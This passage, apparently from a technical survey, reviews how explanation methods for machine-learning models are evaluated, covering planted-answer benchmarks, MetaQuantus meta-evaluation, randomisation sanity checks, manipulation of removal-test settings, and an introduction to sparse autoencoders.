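The surest way to know the correct explanation in advance is to write the model by hand. If a rule flags every payment that is foreign and above €300, anyone can see which features decided a case. Riccardo Guidotti published such tests in 2021, using classifiers made of explicit rules or formulas instead of trained models. As Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out, these classifiers suit only methods that work from inputs and outputs, because they contain no trained network to examine. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this limitation by using handcrafted neural networks that classify their artificial data perfectly. Its tests are not meant to imitate real applications.

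Another way is to generate data from a known formula and train an ordinary model on them. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021), usually called XAI-Bench, draws its data from known distributions, so evaluators can also calculate the exact Shapley values. The model is more realistic but, as *AttributionLab* (2023) notes, it may not use the features that determined the labels. DFKI's catalogue accepts an explanation's match with such data as evidence of faithfulness only if the data allow exactly one line of reasoning.

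Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe an earlier image test in which researchers paste objects into unrelated scenes and give each picture two labels, one for the object and one for the scene. A faithful explanation should highlight the object for a model trained to classify objects, and the background for a model trained to classify scenes.

The remaining method is to insert a shortcut into otherwise natural data, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with wolves and snow. *AIDE* (2024), which explains a prediction by showing relevant training examples, does this with text. One of its planted rules labels every French message as spam. The researchers checked that the model had learned the rule before they scored any explanations, a step that many tests with planted answers skip.

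Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025) show in *Explanations Go Linear* that even handwritten models can be hard to explain. They used Guidotti's formula-based classifiers, with 4 to 64 features, and explained 2,048 inputs for each. They compared the explanations with the planted attributions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and near 0 when they are unrelated. With four features, all of them relevant, LIME scored 0.420 and SHAP 0.303. With 64 features, of which 16 were relevant, LIME's score fell to 0.054 and SHAP's to 0.030.

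In most of the settings Piaggesi and colleagues tested, the best method for rule-based explanations was a plain decision tree fitted to the classifier's outputs. They had expected this because the planted rules also come from decision trees. A method can therefore score well partly because it has the same form as the planted answer.

### OpenXAI and the choice of a correct answer

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) designed the data generator in *OpenXAI* to close the gap between what the data contain and what the model learns. It produces well-separated clusters of points, each with its own influential features and weights. The features are independent, so no other feature can stand in for the ones that determined the labels. Agarwal and colleagues prove that any accurate model trained on these data must follow the planted explanation.

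This guarantee makes a benchmark less realistic, since real features are rarely independent. Leaving out correlation seems to be a serious limitation. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) tested five explanation methods on XAI-Bench and report that correlation between features affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did.

OpenXAI's main comparison with known answers uses logistic regression, a model that multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The weights serve as the correct explanation, so the test can use real data. On HELOC, a dataset of 9,871 credit records with 23 features, the rank correlation with the correct explanation was 1.000 for plain gradients, 0.946 for LIME, 0.291 for SHAP and 0.002 for random numbers.

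SHAP scores low because it measures something different from the model's weights. In a linear model, the gradient for each feature is proportional to its weight, so gradients automatically match this definition of the correct answer. SHAP instead multiplies the weight by the difference between the feature's value and its average. Suppose the amount has the largest weight in a fraud model, but a particular payment is of exactly average size. The amount then ranks first by gradient but has a SHAP value of zero, and both results correctly describe the model. OpenXAI's results support this reading, because multiplying the gradient by the feature's value also lowers its score, from 1.000 to 0.291.

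### Birds made of parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) take the correct explanation from the trained model's behaviour. They drew artificial birds with interchangeable beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings, and chose 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations as species. A program can redraw any bird without its beak, showing the background that the beak had hidden. Half of the 50,000 training images have a random number of parts missing, so the network is also trained on birds without beaks. This avoids the out-of-distribution problem that affects removal tests on photographs.

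They removed each part in turn, recorded how far the score for the correct species fell, ranked the parts by the size of that fall, and compared this ranking with the explanation's. They did this for 24 combinations of network and explanation method. The table gives the rank correlations for four methods on three networks (converted from the original scale, on which 0.5 means no correlation). VGG16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, ViT-B/16 is a transformer, and all three classify at least 98% of the test images correctly. Input × Gradient multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value.

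| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

A different method ranks first on each network, although the images and the task are the same. The ranking on ResNet-50 is uncertain, because retraining the networks changed some of these correlations by up to 0.06. Grad-CAM's drop from 0.50 to 0.10 is much too large for retraining to explain. A ranking of methods obtained with one network may therefore not hold for another that performs the same task equally well.

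The highest correlation among all 24 combinations was 0.58. The methods did better at the easier task of identifying which parts mattered at all. Hesse and colleagues suggest either that the methods cannot convey relative importance reliably or that one number per part is too simple a description of these networks. They acknowledge that the answer they treat as correct has the same limitation, because it comes from removing one part at a time. A few parts may be enough to identify a species, so they accept any such set when checking whether an explanation includes all the relevant parts.

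### Nine methods on three kinds of data

In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this approach to black-and-white images, time series and tables. They define the importance of part j of an input x as

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

where f is the model's output. What "without" means differs between the three kinds of data.

They turned the birds into white silhouettes on a black background and dropped three species that differed from others only in colour, leaving 47. To remove a wing, they painted it black to match the background. The model was a ResNet-50 already trained on ordinary photographs, and they trained only its new final layers. It reached an F1 score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual cases found.

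For the time series, they traced the outline of each silhouette and recorded each point's distance from the bird's centre, which gives a sequence of up to 1,251 numbers. To remove a wing, they deleted it from the picture and traced the outline again. The model applied thousands of random filters to the sequence and fitted a linear classifier to the results, with an F1 of only 0.63.

The table data have three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is positive when

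0.5·sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25·sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125·sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

A neural network trained on about four million examples reached an F1 of 0.98. "Removing" a feature here means lowering its value by one step, for example from 0.90 to 0.89.

They scored explanations mainly by similarity. To calculate it, they scaled the explanation and the correct answer so that each added up to 1, took the smaller of the two numbers for each feature, and summed the results. For example, if the correct answer is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the explanation is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the similarity is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. For images and time series, they also used a ranking measure of how well an explanation separates relevant positions from randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance level.

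Four of the nine methods need a brief introduction. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a reference input. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature combinations. T-SHAP, tested in two variants, calculates Shapley values for stretches of a time series. LORE fits a small decision tree around the input. A dash in the table means that the test was not run.

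| Method | Images, similarity | Images, ranking | Time series, similarity | Time series, ranking | Table data, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.378 | 0.500 | – | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | – | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | – | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.646 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
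| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | 0.709 | – |
| T-SHAP, selected regions | – | – | 0.386 | 0.490 | – |
| T-SHAP, fixed windows | – | – | 0.424 | 0.490 | – |
| LORE | – | – | – | – | 0.784 |

Plain gradients are almost perfect on the tabular data, but on images their similarity is 0.378 and their ranking score is exactly at chance. RISE does best on time series, where KernelSHAP fails almost completely. On images, LIME has the lowest similarity but the highest ranking score. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute this to how LIME and KernelSHAP first divide an image into patches. The patches separate the bird from the black background, which is enough for a good ranking score, but both methods distribute importance badly among the bird's parts. The study concludes that no method works best everywhere and cites the no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues in support.

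### How the design shapes the scores

The near-perfect result for gradients follows almost directly from how the test defines removal. It lowers a feature by 0.01 and records the change in output, which very nearly measures the slope, and a gradient is the slope. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP measured importance against a reference value of zero, which can give the opposite answer. In the formula above, with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2, lowering x₁ by one step reduces the weighted sum by 0.0013 and lowering x₂ reduces it by 0.0037, so x₂ appears almost three times as important. Setting each to zero instead reduces the sum by 0.494 and 0.077, so x₁ appears more than six times as important. The tabular test shows which methods approximate a slope, and a method can fail it while correctly measuring importance in another legitimate sense.

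With only three features, even a meaningless explanation can score well. If the correct answer is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, an explanation that gives every feature one third has a similarity of 0.63. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP all scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on the tabular data. The study reports no score for an equal split or for random numbers, so it is hard to tell whether these methods did better than an uninformative explanation. The missing control matters for time series too. If the correct answer were spread evenly over half of a series, an explanation that weights every time step equally would have a similarity of 0.5, close to the top score of 0.522, from RISE. RISE's ranking score of 0.709 is better evidence that it found relevant stretches.

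On images, the scores vary enormously from one picture to the next. The standard deviation for the three gradient-based methods is about 0.43, around an average of 0.38. Scores between 0 and 1 can only be that scattered if many of them lie near the two ends, so the average describes few actual images. With 470 test images, the averages themselves are accurate to about 0.02. LIME's lower similarity is therefore probably real, while the order of the three gradient-based methods means nothing. (The reported standard deviation for KernelSHAP, 1.210, is impossible for scores between 0 and 1. The same number appears for that method on another measure, so it is probably a copying error.)

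KernelSHAP's poor result on time series may be due more to its settings than to Shapley values. It treated each of up to 1,251 points as a separate feature, whereas T-SHAP, which groups neighbouring points, scored 0.424. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues offer this explanation and add that they used a reduced set of reference data to save computing time. The reference data may matter more than treating points separately, since LIME scored 0.442 and its default settings for tabular data also treat every point as a feature.

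They argue that the weak time-series model does not undermine the test, because the correct answer comes from the model's behaviour whether or not its predictions are right. The correct answer is defined that way, but a bank can learn little from a model with an F1 of 0.63 about models good enough to deploy. The data may also be flawed. Removing a bird's wing changes the length of its outline, so the points that follow the wing may move to other positions in the series, and the change in output would then partly reflect that shift.

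The results also do not isolate the effect of the data type, because the model, the number of features, the meaning of removal and most of the methods change along with it. Only LIME and KernelSHAP appear in all three tests. The FunnyBirds results show that changing the network alone can change how the methods rank. Every test also derives its correct answer by changing one part at a time, so that answer misses interactions and redundancy between parts and tends to favour methods that also change one part at a time.

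### From planted answers to real models

Some recent tests use more complicated scenes. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles, some of them very small, on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Networks trained on these pictures reach about 99% accuracy, so the researchers infer that the networks rely on the shapes and ignore the background. This inference is reasonable, but a network might still recognise a square from one corner. A faithful explanation that marked only that corner would then lose points for leaving out the rest.

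A planted answer is most useful for showing that a method fails. If a method cannot find the deciding feature in a model with three features, a bank has little reason to trust it with 300, provided the method and the planted answer define importance the same way. Success is much weaker evidence that a method works, because it covers only the models, data and settings tested. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods for table data, warns that results may differ on complex real data and on models made of decision trees, which are often used in fraud detection.

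The ranking of explanation methods can change from one test with planted answers to another. LIME clearly beats SHAP in OpenXAI's results for logistic regression, and it beats SHAP in four of the five settings that Piaggesi and colleagues tested with formula-based classifiers. SHAP does better than LIME in every comparison in *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification* (2021), which generates strings of symbols from grammars and plants the answer in part of each string. In the study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, KernelSHAP's explanations are more similar to the known ones on images and table data, while LIME's are more similar on time series.

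There is less evidence on whether results from artificial data hold for real data. Hesse and colleagues write that their findings appear to translate well to real data, because several of them match earlier work. Adding more realistic backgrounds and textures left their results largely unchanged, since the networks learned to ignore the additions. They still recommend testing new methods on natural images as well.

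Piaggesi and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on data with planted explanations and on 18 real datasets. LIME was usually closer to the planted explanations, but SHAP was more faithful on the real data. This reversal is suggestive at best, because almost everything else about the tests changed too. The real data had no known correct explanations, so the researchers measured faithfulness by whether inputs with similar predictions received similar explanations. They also used different models and a different version of SHAP.

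*XAI-Arena* (2026) used language models to rate explanations, and the average faithfulness rating was 4.25 on artificial datasets and 3.84 on real ones. These ratings are closer to a measure of plausibility than faithfulness, so the gap may only mean that explanations of artificial data look more convincing.

Other fields have tested directly whether rankings on artificial data hold on real data, with mixed results. *SPBench* (2026), a benchmark for processing seismic recordings, ranked the same methods on artificial and on field data. On a scale from −1 to 1, the agreement between the two rankings was 0.73, 0.49 and 0.38 for three tasks. If there are no ties, 0.38 means that about 31% of all pairs of methods are in opposite order in the two rankings. In the task with an agreement of 0.49, filling gaps in the recordings, none of the three best methods on artificial data was among the three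 best on field data. *Synthics* (2026), by contrast, found that the possible settings of a machine learning model ranked in nearly the same order on artificial data modelled on physics as on real data. How well a ranking carries over seems to depend on the task and on how closely the artificial data resemble the real data.

Explanation methods are harder to test in this way because the real half of the comparison has no known correct explanations to rank them against. A bank could come closest by planting a shortcut in its own records: it could add an invented merchant code to a small share of past frauds, retrain a copy of its model, confirm on new payments that the copy reacts to the code, and check whether the explanations rank the code first. The rest of the data, including its correlations, would be real. But one strong shortcut is easier to find than the many weak cues that a fraud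 model normally combines, and the test would use a retrained copy rather than the model in service.

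## Experiments that test the metrics themselves

Researchers can test a metric even when nobody knows the correct explanation. They change something that should have a predictable effect on the score, then check whether the score changes as expected. For example, if a bank replaces the attribution for a payment with random numbers, a faithfulness score should get worse. If it adds one cent to the amount and the model's output stays the same, the score should hardly change. Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity this way by mixing growing amounts of noise into an explanation and checking that the metric ranked the noisier versions as less faithful.

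Researchers who propose metrics seldom test them. Gipiškis and Kurasova reviewed eleven surveys of the field and found that few metrics were introduced with any analysis of their sensitivity or stability.

### MetaQuantus step by step

In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a general framework called MetaQuantus. They call a metric valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results under consistent conditions. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid. Checking validity would require knowing the correct explanations, so MetaQuantus tests only reliability.

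The framework changes only the input or the model, because an evaluator can judge how serious either change is from the model's prediction. A change is minor if the predicted class stays the same and disruptive if it doesn't. A good metric should give similar scores after a minor change and clearly different ones after a disruptive one.

The input test adds random noise to every pixel, between −0.001 and 0.001 for a minor change and between 0 and 1 for a disruptive one. The model test multiplies each weight in the network by a random number drawn with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.001 for a minor change or 2 for a disruptive one. The evaluator then recomputes the explanations and their scores, and repeats the whole procedure K times.

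Let q be the original scores for all test inputs and q′ₖ the scores after the k-th change. Let p(q, q′ₖ) be the p-value from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is close to 0 when the two sets of scores clearly differ. MetaQuantus computes four numbers:

score stability = average of p(q, q′ₖ) over k, for minor changes

score reaction = 1 − average of p(q, q′ₖ) over k, for disruptive changes

rank stability = share of cases in which an explanation method keeps its rank after minor changes

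score drop = share of cases in which a method's score gets worse after disruptive changes

A case is one explanation method applied to one input, with its scores averaged over the K repetitions. The overall score is the plain average of the four numbers.

Suppose the bank compares three explanation methods on one payment, and a metric gives them 0.76, 0.86 and 0.66, where higher is better. After a minor change the scores are 0.80, 0.78 and 0.66. The two leading methods have swapped places and only the last has kept its rank, so rank stability is 1/3. After a disruptive change the scores are 0.40, 0.90 and 0.30. Two of the three have fallen, so the score drop is 2/3. If the p-values over many payments average 0.50 for minor changes and 0.05 for disruptive ones, then

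overall score = (0.50 + 0.95 + 0.33 + 0.67) / 4 = 0.61

To check their framework, Hedström and colleagues built a useless metric that always returns the same scores, whatever the model, data or explanation. It got 1 for both kinds of stability and 0 for both kinds of reaction, so its overall score was 0.5. Most metrics also cannot reach the top of the scale. When two sets of scores differ only by chance, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages about 0.5. A metric with any random variation will therefore average about 0.5 for score stability, which limits its overall score to about 0.875.

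### Results for ten metrics

Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics on four sets of images. The table shows their results for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using three explanation methods. The overall scores average the input and model tests, while the last two columns use only the input test.

| Metric | What it measures | Overall | Rank stability | Score drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
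| Pixel-Flipping | Fall in output as top-ranked pixels disappear | 0.698 | 0.707 | 0.574 |
| Model randomisation | Change in the explanation when the model's weights become random | 0.697 | 0.967 | 0.720 |
| Sparseness | Concentration of the attribution on few pixels | 0.636 | 0.870 | 0.653 |
| Local Lipschitz Estimate | Change in the explanation relative to a small input change | 0.615 | 0.916 | 0.431 |
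| Max-Sensitivity | Largest change in the explanation after small input changes | 0.610 | 0.938 | 0.446 |
| Random Logit | Difference between the explanations for two classes | 0.604 | 0.939 | 0.524 |
| Relevance Mass Accuracy | Share of the attribution that lies on the object | 0.580 | 0.750 | 0.570 |
| Complexity | Evenness of the attribution over all pixels | 0.562 | 1.000 | 0.225 |
| Pointing-Game | Whether the top-ranked pixel lies on the object | 0.537 | 0.903 | 0.196 |
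| Faithfulness Correlation | Match between attributions and output changes for random sets of pixels | 0.480 | 0.342 | 0.470 |

Two of these metrics, Pixel-Flipping (a form of the deletion score) and Faithfulness Correlation, are removal tests. Faithfulness Correlation did very badly on rank stability. With three explanation methods it scored 0.342, when random ranking would score 0.333. On the three smaller datasets, which had six methods, it scored between 0.18 and 0.20, when random ranking would score 0.167. A change too small to alter the predicted class reshuffled the methods almost completely. Part of the cause is probably the metric's own randomness. It picked pixels at random and filled them with random values, so it would give somewhat different results if run twice on the same image. These are also rankings for single images, and a ranking averaged over many images could be steadier.

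Pointing-Game has the opposite problem. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, its four numbers in the model test were 1, 0, 1 and 0, the same as those of the useless metric that never changes. Hedström and colleagues attribute this to the boxes that mark where the object is. They cover about 35% of an MNIST picture, and sometimes as much as 64%, so the top-ranked pixel can easily land inside one even if the explanation is poor. On a dataset where the box covers 25%, Pointing-Game's overall score in the input test was 0.87, compared with 0.67 on MNIST.

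The choice of explanation methods had little effect on the overall scores, and the location and complexity metrics behaved similarly on transformer networks. However, all the experiments used image classifiers, and none tested whether the metrics still work on an overfitted model, one that has memorised its training data instead of learning patterns that hold for new data.

A metric can do well on these tests and still measure the wrong thing. Hedström and colleagues warn that reliability does not imply validity. Sparseness, for example, measures only how concentrated an attribution is and never compares it with the model's behaviour, yet it scored 0.636, well above Faithfulness Correlation. If somebody relabelled Sparseness as a faithfulness metric, its MetaQuantus results would not reveal the mistake.

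A valid metric can also fail in MetaQuantus, because the test assumes that explanations of a broken model are worse explanations, which need not be true. Suppose a model is a weighted sum of its inputs and the explanation lists the weights. Infidelity, which compares predicted with actual changes in output, is then exactly 0, the best possible score. If an evaluator scrambles the weights and computes a new explanation, it will list the scrambled weights. Infidelity will correctly be 0 again, because the new explanation is perfectly faithful to the scrambled model. But the test requires the score to get worse, so infidelity would get 0 for both score reaction and score drop.

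### Replacing the model with a random one

An earlier and better-known check applies similar logic to explanation methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared explanations of a trained network with explanations of the same network after replacing its learned weights with random numbers. A random network has learned nothing, so its explanations should look different. If the bank's explanation software gave the same attribution for the €480 payment with a random model as with the real one, the attribution would reflect the payment rather than the model.

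They randomised the network one layer at a time, from the output down to the input, and compared each new explanation with the original. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their explanations changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using any trained model.

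Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient explanations stayed similar when the comparison ignored plus and minus signs, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random. The rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random when the comparison kept the signs.

In a companion check that randomises the data, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The networks could do this only by memorising, and on new images they did no better than guessing. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of the strokes of a digit. The researchers thought an analyst judging only by eye could conceivably take the Integrated Gradients maps for legitimate explanations.

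### Why noise passes

Other researchers began to use the model-randomisation check as a metric, ranking methods by how much their explanations changed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that these rankings disagree with those from removal tests. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 most important patches with blurred copies and recorded how much the network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients in this test, although all three beat it in the randomisation check. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, also beat those three methods in the removal test.

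One reason for the clash is that the check rewards noise. Many studies compare two maps, A and B, with a formula called structural similarity. For a small patch of the picture,

similarity = (2·mean(A)·mean(B) + C₁) / (mean(A)² + mean(B)² + C₁) × (2·cov(A, B) + C₂) / (var(A) + var(B) + C₂)

where cov is the covariance, var is the variance, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Two maps of unrelated noise have zero covariance. If both variances are 1 and C₂ is 0.01, the right-hand fraction is then 0.005, against 0.30 for two maps with a covariance of 0.3. A method that returned random pixels would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks behave rather like noise, which helps explain why gradient methods do so well.

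The other reason is that a partly randomised network still has much in common with the original. Suppose the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake. Random layers above them cannot make the network respond to it, so a faithful explanation should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues prove a formula for the chance that weak signals outweigh strong ones in a random layer. If there are equal numbers of each and the strong ones are at least ten times as large, the chance is at most about 3%.

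Some networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, a ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original scores. The LRP explanations also hardly changed, as a faithful method's should. A method whose explanations changed completely would have done better on the randomisation check.

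The choice of task also affects the results of sanity checks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the tasks Adebayo and colleagues used confound their results, so the experiments do not fully establish which methods ignore the model. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that conclusions from images do not carry over directly to text. They also found that methods which multiply by the input copy its structure into the explanation, so the maps look alike whatever the model's weights.

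Methods can also be adjusted to pass sanity checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified Input × Gradient and LRP to use the gradients for all classes instead of only the chosen one. Both then passed, but the paper presents better explanations only as a possible side effect.

### Repairs and current practice

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two new versions of the sanity check. They also recommend keeping the signs of the attributions, and randomising the network from the input upwards or all at once, so that no trained layers remain below random ones.

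The smooth version reduces noise by adding slight random noise to the input 50 times and averaging the resulting explanations, then compares the averages for the trained and randomised networks. Gradient methods did worse here, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. But the largest gap in similarity between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another. So either noise explains only a small part of the differences between methods, or averaging leaves most of it in place.

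The efficient version does not compare explanations pixel by pixel. It sorts the attribution values of each explanation into bins and calculates the entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. With pᵢ the share of values in bin i,

entropy = −Σ pᵢ·log pᵢ

score = (entropy with random network − entropy with trained network) / entropy with trained network

Suppose the shares for the trained network are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and those for the random network are 25% each. The entropies are 0.94 and 1.39, so the score is 0.47. A method that returns pure noise would score about 0, because its output is equally disordered for both networks. The efficient version therefore avoids the fault that Binder and colleagues found.

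This version assumes instead that a faithful explanation becomes more disordered when the network is random, which is not always true. If a linear model's learned weights are already spread evenly over the bins, randomizing them cannot raise the entropy, so a perfectly accurate list of the weights would score 0 or less. When Hedström and colleagues tested ten explanation methods with this version, none was best across all the tasks.

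The basic principle is still accepted despite the dispute. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the check a necessary condition that even the simplest explanation method should meet. Binder and colleagues agree that changing a model's behaviour should change its explanations. They accept the check as a yes-or-no test of whether randomisation has any effect, but not as a way to rank the methods that pass.

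Practice has changed less. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) tests a new image explanation method by randomising the model's weights from the output down and measuring absolute correlations. This is a reasonable way to show that the explanations respond to those weights, but Binder and colleagues criticised this order of randomisation.

### Choosing settings to pick a winner

The evaluator must choose several settings for a removal test, and often nobody can say which choice is right. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, show how a researcher could exploit this freedom. They compared three explanation methods by a form of the deletion score, where lower is better. On MNIST, with random noise as the replacement value, plain saliency maps scored best (20.23), followed by KernelSHAP (23.94) and LRP (25.19). With a blur instead, LRP scored best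 (19.31), followed by saliency (22.96) and KernelSHAP (24.87). Both replacement values are common in published work.

They then searched 18 combinations of common settings: three numbers of pixels to remove at each step, three replacement values (two kinds of noise and a blur), and whether to rescale the attributions. For each explanation method, they looked for the combination that most improved its score relative to the other two. The table shows the results on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays.

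| Settings | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting settings | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Any of the three methods can rank first, depending on the settings. LRP ranks first with the starting settings but last, by a wide margin, with two other settings. When Saliency or KernelSHAP ranks first, the two are only about 2% apart, and the study gives no margin of error for these averages, so their order is less certain.

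Only scores in the same row are comparable, because this form of the score seems to grow with the number of removal steps. The same effect probably inflates another result, in which Wickstrøm and colleagues improved each method's score separately. Saliency's score on the X-rays fell from 23.28 to 4.23, but removing more pixels at a time reduces the number of steps, which lowers the score regardless of which explanation is being scored.

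On ImageNet, saliency stayed first in all three searches. Its lead over the runner-up was 3% with the starting settings, less than 1% in the search that favoured KernelSHAP, about 3% in the one that favoured LRP, and 13% in the one that favoured saliency. The searches may underestimate how easily a researcher could change the winner, because they maximised a difference between scores, and the settings that maximise it may not be ones under which the favoured method wins. When Wickstrøm and colleagues ranked the methods under all the settings, saliency had the worst average rank on ImageNet, so it must have come last under some of them.

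These average ranks are the defence they propose, which they call the Mean Resilience Rank. The evaluator ranks the methods under every acceptable combination of settings, counting from 0 for the best, and calculates

Mean Resilience Rank = average over settings of (rank / number of methods)

Across all four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41. The ranks vary so much between settings that the difference between LRP and KernelSHAP means little.

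A researcher who must report an average over 18 combinations has less room to choose a favourable one. But somebody still has to decide which settings are acceptable, and Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that a poor choice could make manipulation easier. The average takes a lot of computation, and a method's rank depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Averaging also gives every setting equal weight, however well that setting measures faithfulness. Two of the three replacement values were noise, so if blurring is the better choice for X-rays, the average would mostly reflect the worse choices.

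Reliability tests may not identify the right settings either. Hedström and colleagues used MetaQuantus to compare 12 versions of Faithfulness Correlation that differed in replacement value and number of deleted pixels, and the overall scores were similar.

### Grounds for rejecting a metric

In the MetaQuantus evaluation of metrics on ImageNet, the model-randomisation check had the second-highest overall score, 0.697. Yet a method that returned random pixels would do extremely well on the check. Its scores are fairly consistent, but they partly measure how noisy an explanation is. A metric can therefore do well on a demanding test of reliability without being a valid measure of faithfulness.

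Failing a test is stronger evidence about a metric than passing one, provided the tester correctly predicted how a good metric would behave. If a faithfulness metric gives similar scores to an attribution and to random numbers, that is a good reason to reject it. If a metric's score stays the same after the model changes, the metric may be wrong, or the new explanation may be as faithful as the old one, as with the scrambled linear model.

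*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) proposes a method for reading concepts from a model's neurons and treats its own checks similarly. Two checks compare the readings with meaningless results, and researchers should not interpret the readings if either check fails. Seven others measure how the readings depend on factors such as the number and length of the prompts. Their results restrict how researchers may use the method but do not rule it out. Researchers must repeat the checks for each new model or set of prompts.

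A bank could follow the same procedure with a faithfulness metric. If random attributions scored as well as real ones on its own fraud model, the bank would reject the metric. Otherwise, it would report how the ranking of explanation methods varied with the settings. The bank would still need a case with a known answer, such as a copy of the model with a planted merchant code, to check whether the metric measures faithfulness.

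## Control experiments on explanations of language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it is a poor fit for attribution metrics, which track a single number f(x) while the evaluator changes the input. Suppose the bank uses a language model to answer customers' questions about held payments, and the model writes an 80-token answer. It chose each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and each choice depended on the tokens before it, so there are 80 outputs to explain. If an evaluator deletes a word from the question, the model may write a different answer, without the original tokens to compare. The evaluator could instead measure how probable the original answer remains, but that probability also falls when the model only changes its wording, such as from "we have blocked your card" to "your card is blocked".

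Attributing an answer to the words of the question would also reveal little about the steps between them. Researchers have therefore turned to labels for patterns of activity inside the model and to explanations that the model itself writes. Control experiments have exposed serious weaknesses in the metrics used to evaluate both.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers (2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google). A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because it responds to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that the model stores concepts as directions, which are combinations of these numbers, and that it has far more concepts than numbers, with only a few active at once.

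A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to find these directions. Its encoder converts the model's activity x into strengths z₁, …, zₘ for m features. Its decoder then rebuilds the activity by adding up the features' directions d₁, …, dₘ, each multiplied by its strength:

z = φ(W·x + b)

x̂ = z₁·d₁ + … + zₘ·dₘ + c

W, b and c are learned, as are the directions, and φ sets most of the strengths to zero. In the standard design, training minimises

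|x − x̂|² + λ·(z₁ + … + zₘ)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity, and the second penalises the use of features. Suppose the activity is two numbers, (3, 1). Features pointing along the two axes could rebuild it with strengths 3 and 1, for a total of 4. A single feature pointing at (3, 1) needs a strength of only 3.16, so training favours it. Neither term measures what a feature means. Researchers hope that the directions that describe the activity compactly are also the ones the model uses.

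An SAE for Gemma-2-2B may have 73,728 features, too many to label by hand. A program therefore collects the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and from these a second language model writes a short label, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities".

Researchers usually judge an SAE by four scores. Reconstruction is the share of the variation in the model's activity that the SAE reproduces:

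explained variance = 1 − (average of |x − x̂|²) / (average of |x − mean of x|²)

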